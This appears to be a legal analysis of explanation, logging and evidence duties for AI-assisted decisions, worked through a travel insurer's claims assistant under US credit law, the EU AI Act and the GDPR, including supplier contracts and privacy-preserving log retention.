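US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed internal standards. The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually considered.

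This last condition makes the rule more demanding than a duty to keep logs. Suppose a lender's model uses 500 facts about an applicant and returns a score of 0.31, and the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone below 0.4. The policy completely explains how the score led to a refusal, but "your score was below 0.4" isn't an acceptable reason. The lender has to find out which facts lowered the score. With a simple scorecard, it can look up the points for each fact. With an opaque model, it needs input attribution or a similar method, and it has to know whether the method identifies the right facts.

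In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that lenders who explain a model through an approximation must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with some models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form when the real reason was something else.

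In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents and announced that it would issue guidance only when necessary. A lender would therefore be unwise to rely on a circular, or on the withdrawal of one, to determine its duties. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which contain no exception for AI.

### Which duties apply to the travel insurer?

The insurance entry in Annex III covers only systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The travel assistant does neither, because it assesses claims after the customer has bought the cover. Travel insurance also isn't life insurance. A lawyer might argue that medical cover for travellers is a form of health insurance, but the assistant would still be handling a claim rather than setting a price. The published list of changes in the Omnibus doesn't include any to this entry. The assistant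 is therefore probably not high-risk, and the AI Act's rules on logs and explanations probably don't apply to it.

| Legal duty | What the insurer would owe | Does it apply to the travel claim? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |
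| GDPR, information on automated decisions | The procedure and principles that the insurer actually applied | Only if the decision counts as automated |
| GDPR, general right of access | The customer's personal data | Yes, with some exceptions |
| US law on refused credit | The specific principal reasons | No, because a claim isn't an application for credit |

Whether the decision counts as automated depends largely on what the handler did at step 6 of the claim. A person made the decision if the handler read the doctor's letter and could have reached a different result. If the handler approved every refusal within seconds, a court might well treat the decision as automated despite the approval. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The travel insurer's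 handler may have drawn just as strongly on the label.

The answer also matters because the letter contains health data. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on such data only in narrow circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The insurer would therefore want to prove that the handler really reviewed the claim, which requires a record of what was on the handler's screen and how long the review took.

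Even if the decision wasn't automated, the customer can request a copy of their personal data. This should include the scanned letter and probably the label, since an assessment of a person is information about that person. A customer who compared the scanned text with the paper letter would see the missing word without any explanation from the insurer, and could then ask the insurer to correct the text.

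These conclusions would change if the insurer used the same software to set prices for health insurance. The insurer would then be operating a high-risk system and might become its provider. In that case, the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and grant access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk uses from the start.

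### Who holds the evidence?

Several companies usually each hold part of the evidence about one decision. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides responsibility for agents among four of them. The table lists each company's responsibilities and the evidence it would typically hold.

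| Company | Evidence it typically holds | Duty according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The weights, the exact version and sometimes prompts, outputs and full reasoning | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin, and announce important changes |
| Application developer | The code, instructions and design of the log | Build a log of inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did |
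| Deployer, here the insurer | The claim file, the rules, the approvals and the letter to the customer | Adapt the log to its own use, protect it and monitor it |
| Cloud host | Records of access to servers and stored files | Provide trusted environments that prevent the use of stolen credentials elsewhere |

When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. This is sensible because no individual agent's operator sees the whole chain.

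The duties in the first and last rows come from a principle about identifying agents. The auditability principle assigns tasks only to application developers and deployers. It doesn't require a model supplier to keep an old version of the model for reruns or to release the model's full reasoning, although the insurer may need both and can't produce either itself. The report also asks developers to log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, but they can log only what the agent wrote about that influence, which may not match what actually shaped the decisions.

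Bengio and colleagues describe the report, which isn't binding, as exploratory. They see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This view is somewhat optimistic about EU law, because Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention protection against tampering.

A supplier may know very little about what its model did for a customer. If the model runs inside the customer's closed network, the records of what the model contributed and what a person saw before approving the result may exist only there.

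Contracts can close part of this gap. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The rule exempts free, open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. The travel insurer probably can't rely on this rule, but it can use the GDPR if its supplier processes the customer's data on its behalf. The GDPR requires such a supplier to help with access requests and allow audits of how it handles the data.

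The insurer should negotiate the rest before it processes its first claim. It needs the exact model version identified in every response, notice before the supplier retires that version, a stated retention period for prompts and outputs, and a promise to suspend deletion during a dispute. It also needs a right to share the evidence with a court or an independent auditor. Otherwise the supplier's confidentiality clause could prevent the insurer from defending its decision.

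### Logs, privacy and trade secrets

A detailed log can harm people if someone breaks into it. The travel assistant's log, for example, contains thousands of doctors' letters. Bengio and colleagues report that under Google's approach to agent security, logs are a target for attackers and need separate protection. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act doesn't override these requirements, because its amended text expressly applies data protection law to personal data that companies process under the Act.

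A lawsuit over ChatGPT shows how these aims can conflict. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, who weren't parties to the case. The duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already saved.

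After the dispute over preservation, the publishers sought access to a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that almost all the others had nothing to do with the case. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The judges relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who could see the conversations.

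The travel insurer could use similar compromises, each of which has a cost:

- **Redaction** protects people who read the log for routine purposes. But removing a name doesn't make a doctor's letter anonymous if it describes a rare illness and a hospital stay on a particular date. Removing the dates as well would destroy the evidence that decides whether the illness was pre-existing.
- **Restricted access** preserves the full letter but limits who can open it. The insurer could let its engineers see only times and error codes, and require a claim number and a reason from anyone who wants the letter. It should log these requests too. An outside auditor would still need access to the original.
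- **Time limits** reduce the amount of data that a thief could steal or a court could demand. But a limit that is shorter than the period for contesting a refusal protects the insurer from its customers as well as protecting the customers' privacy.

Restricted access seems the best of these for disputed medical evidence, because it is the only one that preserves all the evidence. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies the same idea to trade secrets. An authority or court sees the full material and decides what to disclose, so a supplier can't keep its instructions from everyone merely by calling them confidential.

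The insurer could also set different time limits for different claims. It could delete the text of undisputed, fully paid claims fairly soon and keep refused claims until the customer can no longer sue. A small random sample of paid claims, kept under restricted access, might be enough for later comparisons.

A complaint should pause the deletion of any records relevant to it. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data that it needs for a legal claim, even if the person has asked for its deletion. A customer who needs the data for their own claim can also ask the company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. The travel customer should make that request in the first letter of complaint, and the insurer should pass it on to its suppliers the same day, since their copies may be deleted first.

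Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain fail verification. One solution is to encrypt each doctor's letter with its own key and chain only the encrypted version. When the time limit expires, the insurer destroys the key, which makes the letter unreadable but still lets an auditor verify that nobody has changed the order of the entries. The insurer has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups, and should record who ordered the destruction and under which rule. Without that record, an auditor couldn't distinguish a routine deletion from an attempt to hide evidence.
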